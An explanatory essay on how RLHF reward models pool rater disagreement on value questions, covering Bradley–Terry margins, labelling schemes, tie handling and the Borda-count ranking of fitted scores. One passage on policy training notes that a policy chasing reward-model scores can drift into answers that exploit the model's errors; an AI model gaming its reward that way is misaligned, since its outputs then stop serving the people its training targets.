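# How rater disagreement on value questions weakens and redirects reward-model training

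## From raters' choices to a trained model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on people's judgments about which answers are better. A developer asks human raters to choose between answers to the same prompt and fits a second model to predict their choices. The developer then trains the language model to write answers that the second model scores highly.

Raters often disagree. A split over arithmetic usually means that somebody made a mistake, but a split over whether a country should take in more immigrants may only reflect the raters' different politics. Standard RLHF treats both kinds of disagreement the same way, combining everyone's choices into a single score for each answer. Its effect on a model's answers to divisive questions is therefore not obvious. One plausible guess is that the effect is small, because opposing votes should largely cancel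 and leave rival answers with nearly the same score. Training should then mostly affect answers to questions on which raters agree.

### Demonstrations and comparisons

Developers first train a language model on an enormous body of writing to predict what text comes next. The resulting model continues a text rather than responding to it. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of a model that follows "What is the capital of France?" with more questions about capitals.

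Supervised fine-tuning corrects this. The developer collects prompts with good answers and trains the model to reproduce those answers, until it responds like an assistant. The later stages use two copies of the fine-tuned model: the *reference model*, which stays frozen, and the *policy*, which continues to change.

OpenAI's InstructGPT, whose methods the company reused for ChatGPT, is the classic case. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, hired about 40 contractors and fine-tuned the model on demonstrations for some 13,000 prompts. The contractors also ranked four to nine of the model's answers at a time, on about 33,000 prompts. Ranking nine answers yields 36 pairwise comparisons. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, that comparisons are also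 easier to give than demonstrations. Most people can say which of two answers has the better tone, but far fewer can write the ideal one.

To save money, Ouyang and colleagues collected only one contractor's judgment for most comparisons. Their data therefore mostly contained one person's vote on one prompt and another person's vote on a similar one. It seldom contained the *vote share* for a particular pair of answers, which is the fraction of the *rater pool* (everyone whose comparisons go into one reward model) that prefers one of them. A model can recover vote shares from such data only by generalizing across similar prompts.

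### The reward model

A *reward model* takes in a prompt and an answer and outputs one number, the answer's score. Developers usually build it from a language model, replacing the layer that predicts the next word with a layer that produces the score. They then need an assumption about how scores relate to choices. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which takes its name from a 1952 paper:

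P(A ≻ B | x) = σ( r(x, A) − r(x, B) ),  where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here x is the prompt, A and B are two answers to it, and r(x, A) and r(x, B) are their scores. P(A ≻ B | x) is the probability that a rater prefers A to B. The logistic function, σ, turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1, and e is the constant, about 2.718. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, take "a rater" to mean a person drawn at random from the population of raters, which makes P(A ≻ B | x) the share of raters who prefer A to B.

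The difference between the two scores is the *reward margin*. It equals the log-odds of the vote share p, ln( p / (1 − p) ). A margin of 0 corresponds to an even split, a margin of 1 to a vote share of 73%, and a margin of 3 to a vote share of 95%.

The predicted choices depend only on the differences between scores for answers to the same prompt. Adding ten points to every answer's score would leave those choices unchanged. The comparisons therefore give no basis for treating a score of 4 on one prompt as equivalent to a score of 4 on another.

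To fit the scores, the developer assigns each recorded choice a loss:

loss = −log σ( r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) )

where y_w is the answer the rater chose and y_l the answer the rater passed over. If the chosen answer already leads by 3 points, the loss is about 0.05. If it trails by 3 points, the loss is about 3.05. Training adjusts the reward model to lower the average loss over all comparisons, which amounts to making the recorded choices as probable as possible. The formula has no term for who made the choice.

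### Training the policy

Human raters take no part in the last stage. The policy writes answers to a fresh set of prompts (about 31,000 for InstructGPT), the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm changes the policy so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Ouyang and colleagues used proximal policy optimization (PPO), which limits how much any single update can change the policy.

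Unrestrained, this process goes wrong. A reward model is an imperfect copy of human judgment, and a policy that chases its scores hard enough can drift into answers that exploit its errors. Developers therefore charge the policy for moving away from the reference model. The full objective is to choose the policy π that maximizes

E_x [ E_y [ r(x, y) ] − β · KL( π(·|x) ‖ π_ref(·|x) ) ]

E_x is an average over the training prompts x, and E_y is an average over the answers y that the policy writes for a given prompt. π(y|x) is the probability that the policy gives answer y to prompt x, and π_ref(y|x) is the same probability for the reference model. The dot in π(·|x) stands for all possible answers. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the policy's distribution over answers is from the reference model's. It is the average of log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) over the policy's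 answers. It is zero when the two models behave identically and grows as the policy gives more probability to answers that the reference model would seldom give.

The number β is the *KL penalty weight*. The larger it is, the closer training keeps the policy to the reference model, even when moving away would increase the reward. Notation varies between papers, which can be confusing. Halpern and colleagues write 1/β where this formula has β, so a larger β in their equations means a weaker penalty. Liu and colleagues write the weight as τ.

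Direct preference optimization (DPO), a popular shortcut, skips the separate reward model and fits the policy directly to the comparisons, using the same Bradley–Terry formula and the same reference model. Since 2022, the basic method of learning from preferences has changed less than the rest of the training process. Lambert describes preference training as now one of several stages, alongside reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics. AI models now supply many of the comparisons that people used to make, though Lambert says the leading laboratories still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage.

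### Contested prompts

A *contested prompt* is one on which raters who judge carefully still prefer different answers because their values or tastes differ. A *consensus prompt* is one on which nearly all raters prefer the same answer.

*Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) contrasts the question "Should we close the gates and stop immigration?" with a request for the current immigration rate. Only the first question calls for a judgment about what ought to happen. The paper sorts a model's answers to such questions by *stance*: support, neutral or oppose. Two raters may agree that an answer is accurate and well written but still disagree over its stance.

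A moral dilemma can be personal, such as whether to turn down a job abroad to look after an ageing parent. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer, 2026) reports experiments on questions of roughly this type. Each question describes an everyday situation and offers two reasonable actions, one for each end of a value dimension such as individualism versus collectivism.

The third example is a matter of taste. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examines cases where raters disagreed, including a request for a refried-bean recipe in the style of "Jabberwocky", Lewis Carroll's nonsense poem. One answer had the line "In the mumbling pot where the sizzle-hiss plays". The other opened "In a kitchen-bramble, where the skillets sing". Choosing between them involves no principle, and further study would not reveal which is correct.

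A rater who prefers one answer may still find the other acceptable. Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Consensus*, gave Malaysian participants three answers to each of 107 locally sensitive prompts and let them accept as many as they liked. Three people judged each prompt. On 79% of the prompts, at least two answers were each accepted by a majority. A forced comparison would have recorded only which answer each person preferred.

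### Splits with other causes

Raters also disagree on prompts that are merely hard. One disagreement that Zhang and colleagues examined was over a number theory problem, where an error in an answer is easy to miss. More time or expertise would reduce this kind of disagreement. Ambiguous prompts also divide raters. When told to "Pretend you are a postgresql server", one model introduced itself as a database and another displayed a command prompt, and both responses were reasonable readings of the request. Ouyang and colleagues asked their contractors to skip prompts whose meaning was very unclear.

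Ambiguity in a question can be hard to separate from differences in people's backgrounds. Chua and colleagues discuss when Malaysia became independent. The Federation of Malaya gained independence in 1957, but Malaysia, which included Sabah and Sarawak, was formed only in 1963. The date a person finds natural may depend on the history of the region they come from.

Careless or empty answers are a different problem. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) borrow the term "non-attitudes" from survey research for responses that people give without holding an opinion. They cite a 1964 study by Philip Converse in which many people gave essentially random answers when asked the same political question again months later. Asking the same question again is therefore one way to distinguish these answers from real disagreement. On a contested prompt, raters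 disagree with one another but each would make the same choice next month, whereas a rater with no opinion contradicts their own earlier choice. Many judgments fall between these cases, because people often form a preference on the spot from whatever considerations the wording brings to mind. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that this is particularly common on value questions, so the words "judging carefully" in the definition of a contested prompt exclude many responses.

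Finally, a prompt may divide the public without dividing the raters. Chua and colleagues cite a 2024 survey of young Malaysians on whether to keep special privileges for Bumiputera, a category that covers ethnic Malays and indigenous peoples. The national sample split 49% to 48%, but 73% of Malay respondents favored the privileges and 65% of East Malaysians favored equal treatment. Suppose raters split between two answers as these respondents split between the two policies. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a pool that matched the national sample would produce a margin close to 0. A pool of young Malays would produce a margin of about 1 in favor of one answer, and a pool of young East Malaysians a margin of about 0.6 in favor of the other.

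Whether a prompt is contested depends on the raters as well as the prompt, and real rater pools can be narrow. The InstructGPT contractors were mostly English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia, and OpenAI selected them partly for how often they agreed with its researchers on a test task. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that the group did not represent the people the model would affect.

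A contested prompt and a badly judged one can look identical in the comparison data. A split of fifty votes each way could come from conviction, confusion or boredom.

### The argument in three premises

The guess that training does little on divisive questions can now take a more exact form.

1. Raters split on value questions.
2. Pooling their choices turns those splits into small reward margins.
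3. Training moves the policy less on prompts where the *reward spread* is small.

Conclusion: training concentrates on consensus prompts.

The first premise has to be true of the people in the rater pool, while the second concerns the reward model. If 52% of raters prefer one answer and 48% the other, the margin between the two rewards should be only 0.08 under the Bradley–Terry formula. Zhang and colleagues likewise say that when raters disagree, a reward model should ideally score the answers as tied or give its preferred answer a smaller advantage.

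The third premise concerns *optimization pressure*, which is how strongly training pushes the policy's answers to a given prompt away from the reference model's. Reward spread is the standard deviation of the scores of the answers that a model samples for one prompt. It is distinct from disagreement among raters, which on this argument should reduce it. When all the answers score alike, shifting probability from one to another gains no reward but still adds to the KL penalty. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that when reward variance, the square of the spread, is low across the training prompts, the policy improves very slowly, however accurately the reward model ranks the answers.

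The second premise is about margins between pairs of answers and the third is about the spread of rewards across many answers, so connecting them takes an extra step. Razin and colleagues note that the reward variance equals half the average squared margin between two answers drawn independently from the policy. Small margins between all the answers the policy samples therefore guarantee a small spread. But those answers may differ in clarity or accuracy as well as in stance, and raters who are evenly divided on immigration can still agree that one answer is poorly written.

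With the same KL penalty and amount of training, the model's responses should change less on contested prompts than on consensus prompts, but they can still change. Dierking and colleagues warn that training can turn even the small reward gap left by a slight majority into a strong preference for the majority's view, and a weak KL penalty makes this easier.

Some training algorithms use per-prompt normalization, which interferes with the third premise. They subtract the mean reward of a prompt's sampled answers from each reward and divide by the standard deviation, so rewards with a tiny spread end up on the same scale as rewards with a large one.

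## Why pooling split votes shrinks the reward margin

The second premise, that pooling turns split votes into small margins, depends on the loss developers minimize to fit a reward model. For two answers and many votes, the premise follows from a short calculation. Real training data is messier, and some common ways of preparing it undo the effect.

### The two-answer case

Take one prompt with two answers, A and B, and suppose that a share p of the rater pool prefers A. Let m be the reward margin, r(x, A) − r(x, B). Every vote for A adds −log σ(m) to the loss and every vote for B adds −log σ(−m), so the average loss per vote is

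L(m) = −p · log σ(m) − (1 − p) · log σ(−m)

The slope of this curve is σ(m) − p. The loss falls as m rises until σ(m) reaches p, and climbs after that. Its only minimum is therefore at σ(m) = p, which gives

m = ln( p / (1 − p) )

An even split produces a margin of 0, a 60/40 split a margin of 0.41, and a 95/5 split a margin of 2.94.

The slope also shows how opposing votes cancel. Each vote for A pulls the margin up with a force of 1 − σ(m), and each vote for B pulls it down with a force of σ(m). Suppose 100 raters split 60 to 40 in favor of A and the margin stands at 2, where σ(m) is 0.88. The 60 votes for A pull up with a total force of about 7, while the 40 votes for B pull down with about 35. The margin therefore falls to 0.41, where the two forces balance at 24 each.

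Near an even split, each extra percentage point of support adds only about 0.04 to the margin, so a 70% majority produces a margin of just 0.85. The margin grows much faster as support approaches 100%. Going from 95% to 99% support adds more than going from 50% to 80%.

With three or more answers, the result needs a further condition. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) prove in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that minimizing the Bradley–Terry loss brings the model's predicted vote shares as close as possible to the real ones in KL divergence. The match is exact if some set of scores can produce all the real vote shares at once. Often none can, because A's margin over C must equal A's margin over B plus B's margin over C. If A beats B by 60/40 and B beats C by 60/40, each margin should be about 0.41, so A should lead C by 0.81 and win 69% of the votes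 against it. But real raters might split evenly between A and C. If each pair has equally many votes, the best-fitting scores then put A ahead of C by 0.27, so an even split does not guarantee a margin of zero.

### Two camps

Suppose the two answers take opposite sides on immigration. Camp 1 makes up 60% of the rater pool, and each of its members has a personal margin of 4 in favor of A. Members of camp 2 have a margin of 4 in favor of B. A margin of 4 means that a rater picks their own side's answer 98.2% of the time. The pooled vote share for A is

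0.6 × 0.982 + 0.4 × 0.018 ≈ 0.596

and the pooled margin is ln(0.596 / 0.404), or about 0.39. Nobody in the pool holds that view. A reward model fitted to camp 1 alone would give a margin of 4, and one fitted to camp 2 alone would give −4.

The camps are an example of *hidden context*, meaning anything that affects a rater's choice but is missing from the reward model's input. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) points out that standard preference learning assumes there is none.

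Pooling discards most of the information about how strongly raters feel. If every rater's margin doubled from 4 to 8, the pooled margin would rise only from 0.39 to 0.41, because raters who already choose their preferred answer 98% of the time can't choose it much more often.

The pooled score can even favor the side with the weaker preference. If camp 1 prefers A by a margin of 2 and camp 2 prefers B by a margin of 8, the average margin across all raters favors B by 2 points. But A still gets 53% of the votes, so the reward model scores A higher by 0.11.

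More votes of the same kind would not solve this problem. Halpern and colleagues explain that two populations can produce identical vote shares even when the answer that is better on average differs between them. Under some assumptions, asking each rater for two comparisons instead of one can reveal what types of rater the pool contains. How long a rater takes to choose may also indicate how strong the preference is.

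### The same split from different causes

Three rater pools can each split 50/50 between answers A and B for different reasons, and all three produce a margin of 0. In the first, half the raters firmly prefer A and half firmly prefer B. In the second, everyone finds the answers equally good, but the form requires a choice. In the third, people click at random to finish sooner.

No number of ordinary votes would distinguish these pools. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) prove in *What Does Disagreement Mean?* that anonymous forced choices reveal the balance of opinion on a pair, but not whether a split comes from lasting disagreement, random choice or hidden indifference. They also show what extra data would help identify the source.

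One option is to repeat questions, which also exposes non-attitudes. Subtracting how often raters contradict themselves from how often different raters disagree measures the lasting part of the disagreement. In the two-camp example with margins of 4, different raters would disagree 48% of the time, and a rater would contradict themselves less than 4% of the time. Indifferent raters and raters who click at random both contradict themselves half the time, so repeated questions cannot separate them, but an option to abstain can if indifferent raters use it. In simulations by Saravanan and colleagues, a rule that used only ordinary votes identified the cause of a split about as well as chance, even with 512 votes per question, while a rule that also used repeated questions and abstentions identified it reliably.

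Careless votes shrink margins on consensus prompts too. If a fifth of the votes on a 95/5 prompt were coin tosses, the majority's share would drop to 86% and the margin from 2.94 to 1.82. Such noise seems common. Ghafouri and colleagues searched two preference datasets for cases where one person's scores for very similar prompts and answers differed by at least 15 points. They found that the typical rater was routinely inconsistent in this way, and that the inconsistencies did not come from just a few unreliable people.

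Difficulty also lowers agreement. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), an OpenAI project that preceded InstructGPT, the researchers agreed on about 65% of the hardest comparisons and 80% of the easiest. They agreed on about 95% of the comparisons they had discussed. This suggests that much of their disagreement arose because one person had noticed something another had missed.

Overall agreement rates are not much help in finding contested prompts. Ouyang and colleagues report that InstructGPT's contractors agreed with each other about 73% of the time. If every comparison had been equally divisive, this rate would correspond to a vote share of about 84% and a margin of 1.6. But the same rate could come from a mixture of near-unanimous and evenly split comparisons.

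A small margin therefore shows only that the pooled votes do not clearly favor either answer. In *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) note that a Bradley–Terry model can represent disagreement only by shrinking the margin, so some researchers use reward models that predict both a mean and a variance for each answer.

### How labelling changes the margin

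The log-odds result assumes that the reward model learns from votes in their true proportions, which depends on how the developer turns votes into training labels. The table shows the effect on a pair of answers that splits raters 60/40.

| Labelling scheme | Training label | Resulting margin |
|---|---|---|
| One vote per pair | "A wins" with 60% probability, otherwise "B wins" | About 0.41 if the model generalizes across similar prompts; large in either direction if it memorizes |
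| Soft label | 0.6 for A | 0.41 |
| Majority label | "A wins" | Large |
| Explicit ties | Votes for A, votes for B, and ties | Depends on how the developer counts the ties |
| Split pairs discarded | None | Whatever the model infers from other prompts |

Collecting **one vote per pair** is the cheapest scheme. The summarization project usually did this so that it could cover more comparisons, and InstructGPT mostly did the same. *ResponseRank* (2025) still treats it as typical. Its experiments imitate ordinary RLHF data by using one of the four votes on each pair in MultiPref, a public dataset of about 10,000 answer pairs.

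A single vote gives very little information about the reward margin. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2024), in *Iterative Data Smoothing*, consider an answer whose reward is 1 point higher than the other's, so that 73% of raters would choose it. If the data contains only one vote on that pair, the loss keeps falling as the margin grows in favor of whichever answer won. The best-fitting margin is therefore infinite, and there is a 27% chance that it favors the worse answer.

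Votes on other prompts can correct this. For example, 1,000 similar questions about immigration might get one vote each, 600 for the restrictive answer and 400 for the permissive one. If the reward model treats the questions alike, its loss is the same as if 1,000 people had voted on a single question, and its margin settles at 0.41. A model with enough capacity and training time could instead memorize every vote, producing 600 large margins in one direction and 400 in the other. These might partly cancel in an average over all the prompts, but the margin on each prompt would still be large.

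Developers have practical reasons to prevent memorization. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all their comparisons together, their reward model overfitted after a single pass through the data because each answer appeared in several comparisons. Keeping all comparisons for a prompt in one batch fixed the problem. Zhu and colleagues propose gradually replacing the recorded votes with the reward model's own predicted probabilities, which keeps a single vote from producing an extreme margin.

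Training repeatedly on the same vote can make an image classifier worse at predicting the spread of human labels. Gheibi and Ghazizadeh (2026), in *Same Target, Different Basins*, used 10,000 small photographs that many people had labelled. When they drew a new vote for each image on every pass through the data, the classifier predicted the spread as well as one trained on the full distributions, with an error (negative log-likelihood) of 0.50. When they kept each vote for 50 passes, the error rose to 0.67. RLHF data with one vote per pair is like the second setup because the vote stays the same on every pass, although reward models are usually trained for far fewer passes.

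A **soft label** is the observed vote share. It replaces p in the loss above, so the margin for a 60/40 pair is 0.41 even without similar prompts in the data. Developers can get the same result by entering each vote as a separate training example, as Zhang and colleagues did in some of their experiments. *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) argues for training on the full distribution because, where people systematically disagree, it is a much better estimate of opinion than any one person's vote.

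Small panels weaken this advantage. Three raters drawn from a 60/40 pool all agree 28% of the time, and their soft label is then as extreme as a single vote. Soft labels also omit who voted for what. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) note in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* that infinitely many mixtures of individual preferences can produce the same vote shares.

**Majority labels.** Both Fang and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues describe it as standard practice to replace several votes with the majority's choice. This removes the very information that should make the margin small. With a large panel, a 60/40 prompt gets the label "A wins" almost every time, just as a unanimous prompt does. (Across many answers, this amounts to what voting theorists call the Copeland rule.)

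When the majority vote sets the label, adding raters makes a contested prompt look less contested. Three raters from a 60/40 pool produce a majority for A 65% of the time. A reward model that generalizes over many such prompts would learn a margin of 0.61 instead of 0.41, a fairly mild exaggeration. With 101 raters per prompt, the majority would favor A about 98% of the time and the margin would be close to 4.

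With an even number of raters, the developer also needs a rule for breaking ties. *Whose Gold?* (2026) reports that the two expert raters for each MultiPref pair disagreed 50.1% of the time, so for about half the dataset, any "expert majority" would depend on that rule. In the photograph experiment, training on majority labels gave an error of 0.73, compared with 0.51 for soft labels.

How developers handle ties changes the reward margin. Suppose 30 of 100 raters prefer A, 20 prefer B and 50 think the answers are equally good. If everyone must choose and the indifferent raters split evenly, A wins 55 to 45 and the margin is 0.20. If raters can mark ties and the developer discards them, A wins 30 to 20 and the margin is 0.41. Ties made up 26% of the MultiPref votes used in *ResponseRank*, which ignored them.

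Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024), in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, analyze a Bradley–Terry model with an added parameter, θ, for how readily raters declare a tie. They prove that if raters behave this way, forcing them to choose shrinks the fitted margin by at most ln((1 + θ²) / (2θ)). When θ is 3, equally good answers tie half the time, and a true margin of 2 shrinks to 1.61. Their experiments used ties labelled by language models because human data with ties was scarce.

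A tie option helps separate indifference from opposition in the data, since raters who firmly disagree will seldom declare a tie. The scores still cannot represent this difference, because for a fixed θ, 100 ties and 50 firm votes on each side both give a margin of 0.

**Discarding split pairs.** NVIDIA's public HelpSteer2 dataset has about 10,000 pairs of answers, and raters scored each answer separately for helpfulness on a five-point scale. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) collected at least three ratings per answer and added two more when the first three differed widely. They kept the three ratings that agreed most, then dropped about 10% of the samples because even those ratings were too far apart. The final dataset left out about half of the annotations. The team acknowledged that some of the differences could reflect personal preference. When Zhang and colleagues restored the missing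 annotations, they found diverging preferences on 24% of the pairs.

For the companion dataset, *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), raters compared the answers directly. It also excluded 10% of tasks for disagreement and separately left out of training the 22% of samples whose average preference rounded to zero.

Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) used similar rules in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, a larger successor with a scale from −3 (the first answer is much better) to +3 (the second is much better). The rules treat similar disagreements very differently:

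- Ratings of −2, +2 and +2 are too far apart, so the pair is gone.
- Ratings of −1, +1 and +1 stay in the dataset, but their average rounds to zero and the pair plays no part in reward-model training.
- Ratings of −2, −2, −2, +2 and +2 become −2, −2 and −2 after the removal of outliers. A 60/40 split enters training as a unanimous preference.

The reward model can still assign a large margin to a discarded pair. During policy training, it scores answers to similar prompts using what it learned from the remaining pairs. If it learned to reward long or confident answers on prompts where raters agreed, it may also give the longer or more confident answer a much higher score on a contested prompt.

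### When the second premise holds

The log-odds formula is exact for two answers when votes are unlimited and the reward model can give each answer any score. In practice, pooling should produce a small margin on a contested prompt if five conditions hold:

1. **The rater pool is closely divided.** For a margin below 0.5, neither answer can have more than 62% of the votes.
2. **The labels preserve the proportions.** Soft labels do this, and so does one vote per pair if the developer assigns raters at random. Majority labels and filters for agreement do not.
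3. **The input does not reveal the rater's camp.** If raters write their own prompts, for example, the wording may give away their politics, and the reward model could learn a large margin for each side.
4. **The reward model generalizes.** It must combine votes across similar prompts without memorizing individual labels, especially when each pair has only one vote.
5. **The other comparisons are compatible with a near-tie.** If one answer does much better than the other against third answers, the best-fitting scores may separate them even though raters split evenly between the two.

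Developers can meet the second condition when they prepare the data, but they have to test generalization on the trained reward model. Zhang and colleagues found that their reward model still strongly favored one answer on many pairs where raters had split, even after they trained it on every vote.

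## What the pooled score ranks: the Borda count

A language model can answer a question about immigration in thousands of ways, and the reward model must score them all. When no set of scores can match every vote share, the fitted scores are a compromise that ranks the answers by an old voting rule, the Borda count.

### The Borda score

The Borda count is named after Jean-Charles de Borda, who proposed it in 18th-century France. Each voter ranks the candidates, and a candidate gets one point for every rival ranked below it on each voter's list. The candidate with the most points wins.

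Dividing the points by the number of voters and rivals turns them into a probability. The *Borda score* of an answer y to a prompt x is the probability that a random rater prefers y to a randomly drawn alternative z:

Borda(y) = E_z [ P(y ≻ z | x) ]

Anand Siththaranjan, Cassidy Laidlaw and Dylan Hadfield-Menell prove in *Distributional Preference Learning* that when hidden context affects the raters' choices, Bradley–Terry fitting gives one answer a higher reward than another exactly when its Borda score is higher. The theorem assumes unlimited votes and a reward model that can give each answer any score. The "randomly drawn" alternatives come from whatever distribution supplied the answers in the training comparisons.

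### Why the theorem holds

Halpern and colleagues give a short proof. Let D(z) be the probability that answer z comes up as a candidate for comparison. If the score of answer y rises slightly, the average loss changes at the rate

D(y) · Σ_z D(z) · [ σ( r(y) − r(z) ) − P(y ≻ z) ]

The part in square brackets is the slope σ(m) − p from the two-answer case, and the sum averages it over all of y's opponents. At the minimum the whole expression is zero for every answer, so

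Σ_z D(z) · σ( r(y) − r(z) ) = Borda(y)

The left side is the average win rate that the scores predict for y, and the right side is its real average win rate. The fitted scores therefore match every answer's average win rate, even if they mispredict how often one answer beats another in individual pairs.

Let f(t) = Σ_z D(z) · σ( t − r(z) ), the average win rate of an answer with score t. This function is the same for every answer and always rises with t. Since Borda(y) = f( r(y) ), one answer has a higher Borda score than another exactly when it has a higher reward.

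Sometimes the loss has no minimum. If an answer wins every comparison, for example, raising its score always lowers the loss. *Distributional Preference Learning* adds a small penalty on large scores to prevent this. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) show in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* that the penalty only adds a term proportional to r(y) to the left side of the equation, which leaves the ranking unchanged.

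Most of this is much older than language models. Halpern and colleagues trace the win-rate equation to a 1929 paper by Ernst Zermelo on scoring tournaments. Bradley and Terry rediscovered it in 1952, and Lester Ford did so in 1957. These early versions assumed that one set of true scores had generated all the results, so they did not allow for real disagreement. *Relationships between Borda voting and Zermelo ranking* (Anderson, Dandurova and colleagues, 2009) stated the connection with Borda in nearly its present form.

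*Distributional Preference Learning* also checked the theorem on artificial data, using the numbers from 0 to 1 as options. An option *a* below 0.8 was worth *a* to every rater, while an option *a* above 0.8 was worth 2*a* to half the raters and nothing to the rest. The average value therefore rises steadily across the whole range, but the Borda score climbs to about 0.9 and then falls to about 0.45 where the raters start to disagree. The fitted scores closely followed the Borda score rather than the average.

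The scores in a real reward model cannot be set independently, because the same parameters produce all of them. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) points out that the Borda result depends on being able to set them independently. Under Borda, an answer that everybody prefers to another always scores higher. But Halpern and colleagues describe cases in which a reward model that computes a weighted sum of fixed features ranks such a pair in the wrong order, because the weights that best fit all the other comparisons give the less preferred answer a higher score.

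### Left, right and balanced answers

Suppose a prompt about immigration has three answers: one left-wing, one right-wing and one balanced. Forty percent of the raters rank them left, balanced, right, and another 40% rank them in reverse. The remaining 20% are centrists who put the balanced answer first and split evenly on which of the other two comes second. Everyone votes according to their ranking.

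| Comparison | Votes | Fitted margin |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced against left | 60/40 | 0.41 |
| Balanced against right | 60/40 | 0.41 |
| Left against right | 50/50 | 0 |

In this case the scores match all three vote shares exactly. The two political answers tie, as the second premise implies, but the balanced answer scores higher than both, even though it has the fewest first-choice supporters.

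Without the centrists, every pair splits 50/50 and all the margins are zero. The argument in three premises is about contested prompts like this one, where every response gets the same pooled score.

It takes very little to disturb it. Keep the two equal camps and add a fourth answer in which the model declines to discuss politics. Each camp likes this less than the balanced answer but more than the other side's answer, so the rankings are

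- left, balanced, refusal, right (50% of raters)
- right, balanced, refusal, left (50% of raters)

The balanced answer still splits the vote evenly with each political answer, but it always beats the refusal, while each political answer beats the refusal only half the time. If all pairs are equally common in the data, the fitted scores put the balanced answer 0.53 above both political answers and the refusal 0.53 below them. The balanced answer ranks first even though no rater is a centrist and no rater's opinion of the original three answers has changed.

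### When the majority's choice comes second

Now suppose that 60% of raters rank three answers A, B, C and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. If each pair gets the same number of votes, the fitted scores are a poor match for the individual pairs:

| Comparison | Real vote share | Share the scores predict |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 60% | 42% |
| A over C | 60% | 78% |
| B over C | 100% | 82% |

A beats both of the other answers by 60/40. The vote between A and B alone would put A 0.41 above B, but the fitted scores put B about 0.31 above A. This happens because the fit preserves each answer's average win rate, which is 70% for B and 60% for A.

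Counting places gives the same result. The larger camp ranks A one place above B. The smaller camp ranks B two places above A, with C between them, so each of its members counts twice as much. B therefore scores higher than A, because 0.4 × 2 is more than 0.6 × 1.

According to *Differential Voting* (2026), the Bradley–Terry loss always follows the majority on a single pair of answers, but summing the loss over many pairs produces a ranking that behaves like a Borda count and can go against the majority on some of those pairs.

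Lopsided votes can also produce equal scores. This happens when three equal camps of raters rank the answers A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. Two thirds of the raters prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. This is the Condorcet paradox, in which majority preferences form a cycle even though each rater's preferences are consistent. Each answer wins half its comparisons on average, so all three get the same score.

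With several answers, score margins are small only when the answers' average win rates are close. Raters can therefore disagree on a prompt without its scores being flat, and the scores can be flat even when votes on individual pairs of answers are not close.

### The effect of which answers raters compared

*Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) uses the Condorcet paradox to show that the fitted reward depends on which pairs are in the dataset. Suppose the raters in the three equal camps compare only A with B and B with C. The scores then fit both vote shares perfectly, with margins of 0.69 each, which puts A 1.39 ahead of C. That margin implies that 80% of raters prefer A to C, but only a third do.

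How often each answer appears also affects which one scores highest. In the A, B, C example with 60% and 40% camps, if A and B appear equally often, B gets the highest score when C makes up more than a fifth of the sampled answers, and A does when C makes up less. Collecting more votes would not resolve this difference, because each result is correct for its own mix of answers.

Even a rarely sampled answer can change how the pooled score ranks the others. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) describes two equal groups of users who disagree strongly about two answers and care less about a third. Raising the third answer's share of the samples from 2% to 4% reverses the order of the first two.

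In RLHF, the samples usually come from a language model, which tends to repeat the same few answers in slightly different words. Voting theorists call candidates *clones* if every voter ranks them next to each other, and adding clones can change the winner of a Borda election. In the example above, C is a clone of B. It could be B with a clumsy sentence added. All the raters consider C a little worse than B, and each rater ranks both above A or both below A. Adding C moves B from 0.41 behind A to 0.31 ahead.

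Procaccia and colleagues prove that standard reward fitting lacks "robustness to approximate clones", the property that adding a near-duplicate answer barely changes any of the scores. In a small experiment, they had OpenAI's GPT-4o mini answer the prompt "Describe Paris" and play three types of rater, who valued food, art and romance differently. A reward model trained on the original comparisons gave descriptions about romance the highest average score. After the researchers added near-duplicates, descriptions about art scored highest.

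Their remedy gives less weight to answers that have many close neighbors, and in the experiment it kept the average scores for all three topics roughly steady. But it depends on a measure of distance between answers, and Halpern and colleagues observe that somebody still has to decide which answers count as close. That decision is awkward on value questions, because two paragraphs might share nearly all their words and take opposite stances.

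The Paris experiment used simulated raters and deliberately added clones, and Procaccia and colleagues say it does not show how common the problem is in practice. It is harder to dismiss the theoretical point that the margin between a left-wing and a right-wing answer depends partly on what else the model wrote.

### Votes and strength of preference

Economists often judge a collective choice by its *expected utility*, the average benefit across everyone affected. *Distributional Preference Learning* contrasts this with the Borda score using a hypothetical chatbot that advises American high school students on college applications. The company asks its customers whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, a federal aid program for low-income students. Most customers come from richer families and would prefer other content, so the chatbot learns to mention the grant less often.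 This saves the majority a little reading but may leave poorer students unable to afford college.

As with the two camps, the votes barely reflect how much each side stands to gain or lose. If 80% of the students would rather not read about the grant, the reward margin is 1.39 against mentioning it, however much the other 20% would gain. The raters disagree because their circumstances differ, but the margin is still far from zero, and training would push firmly toward leaving the grant out.

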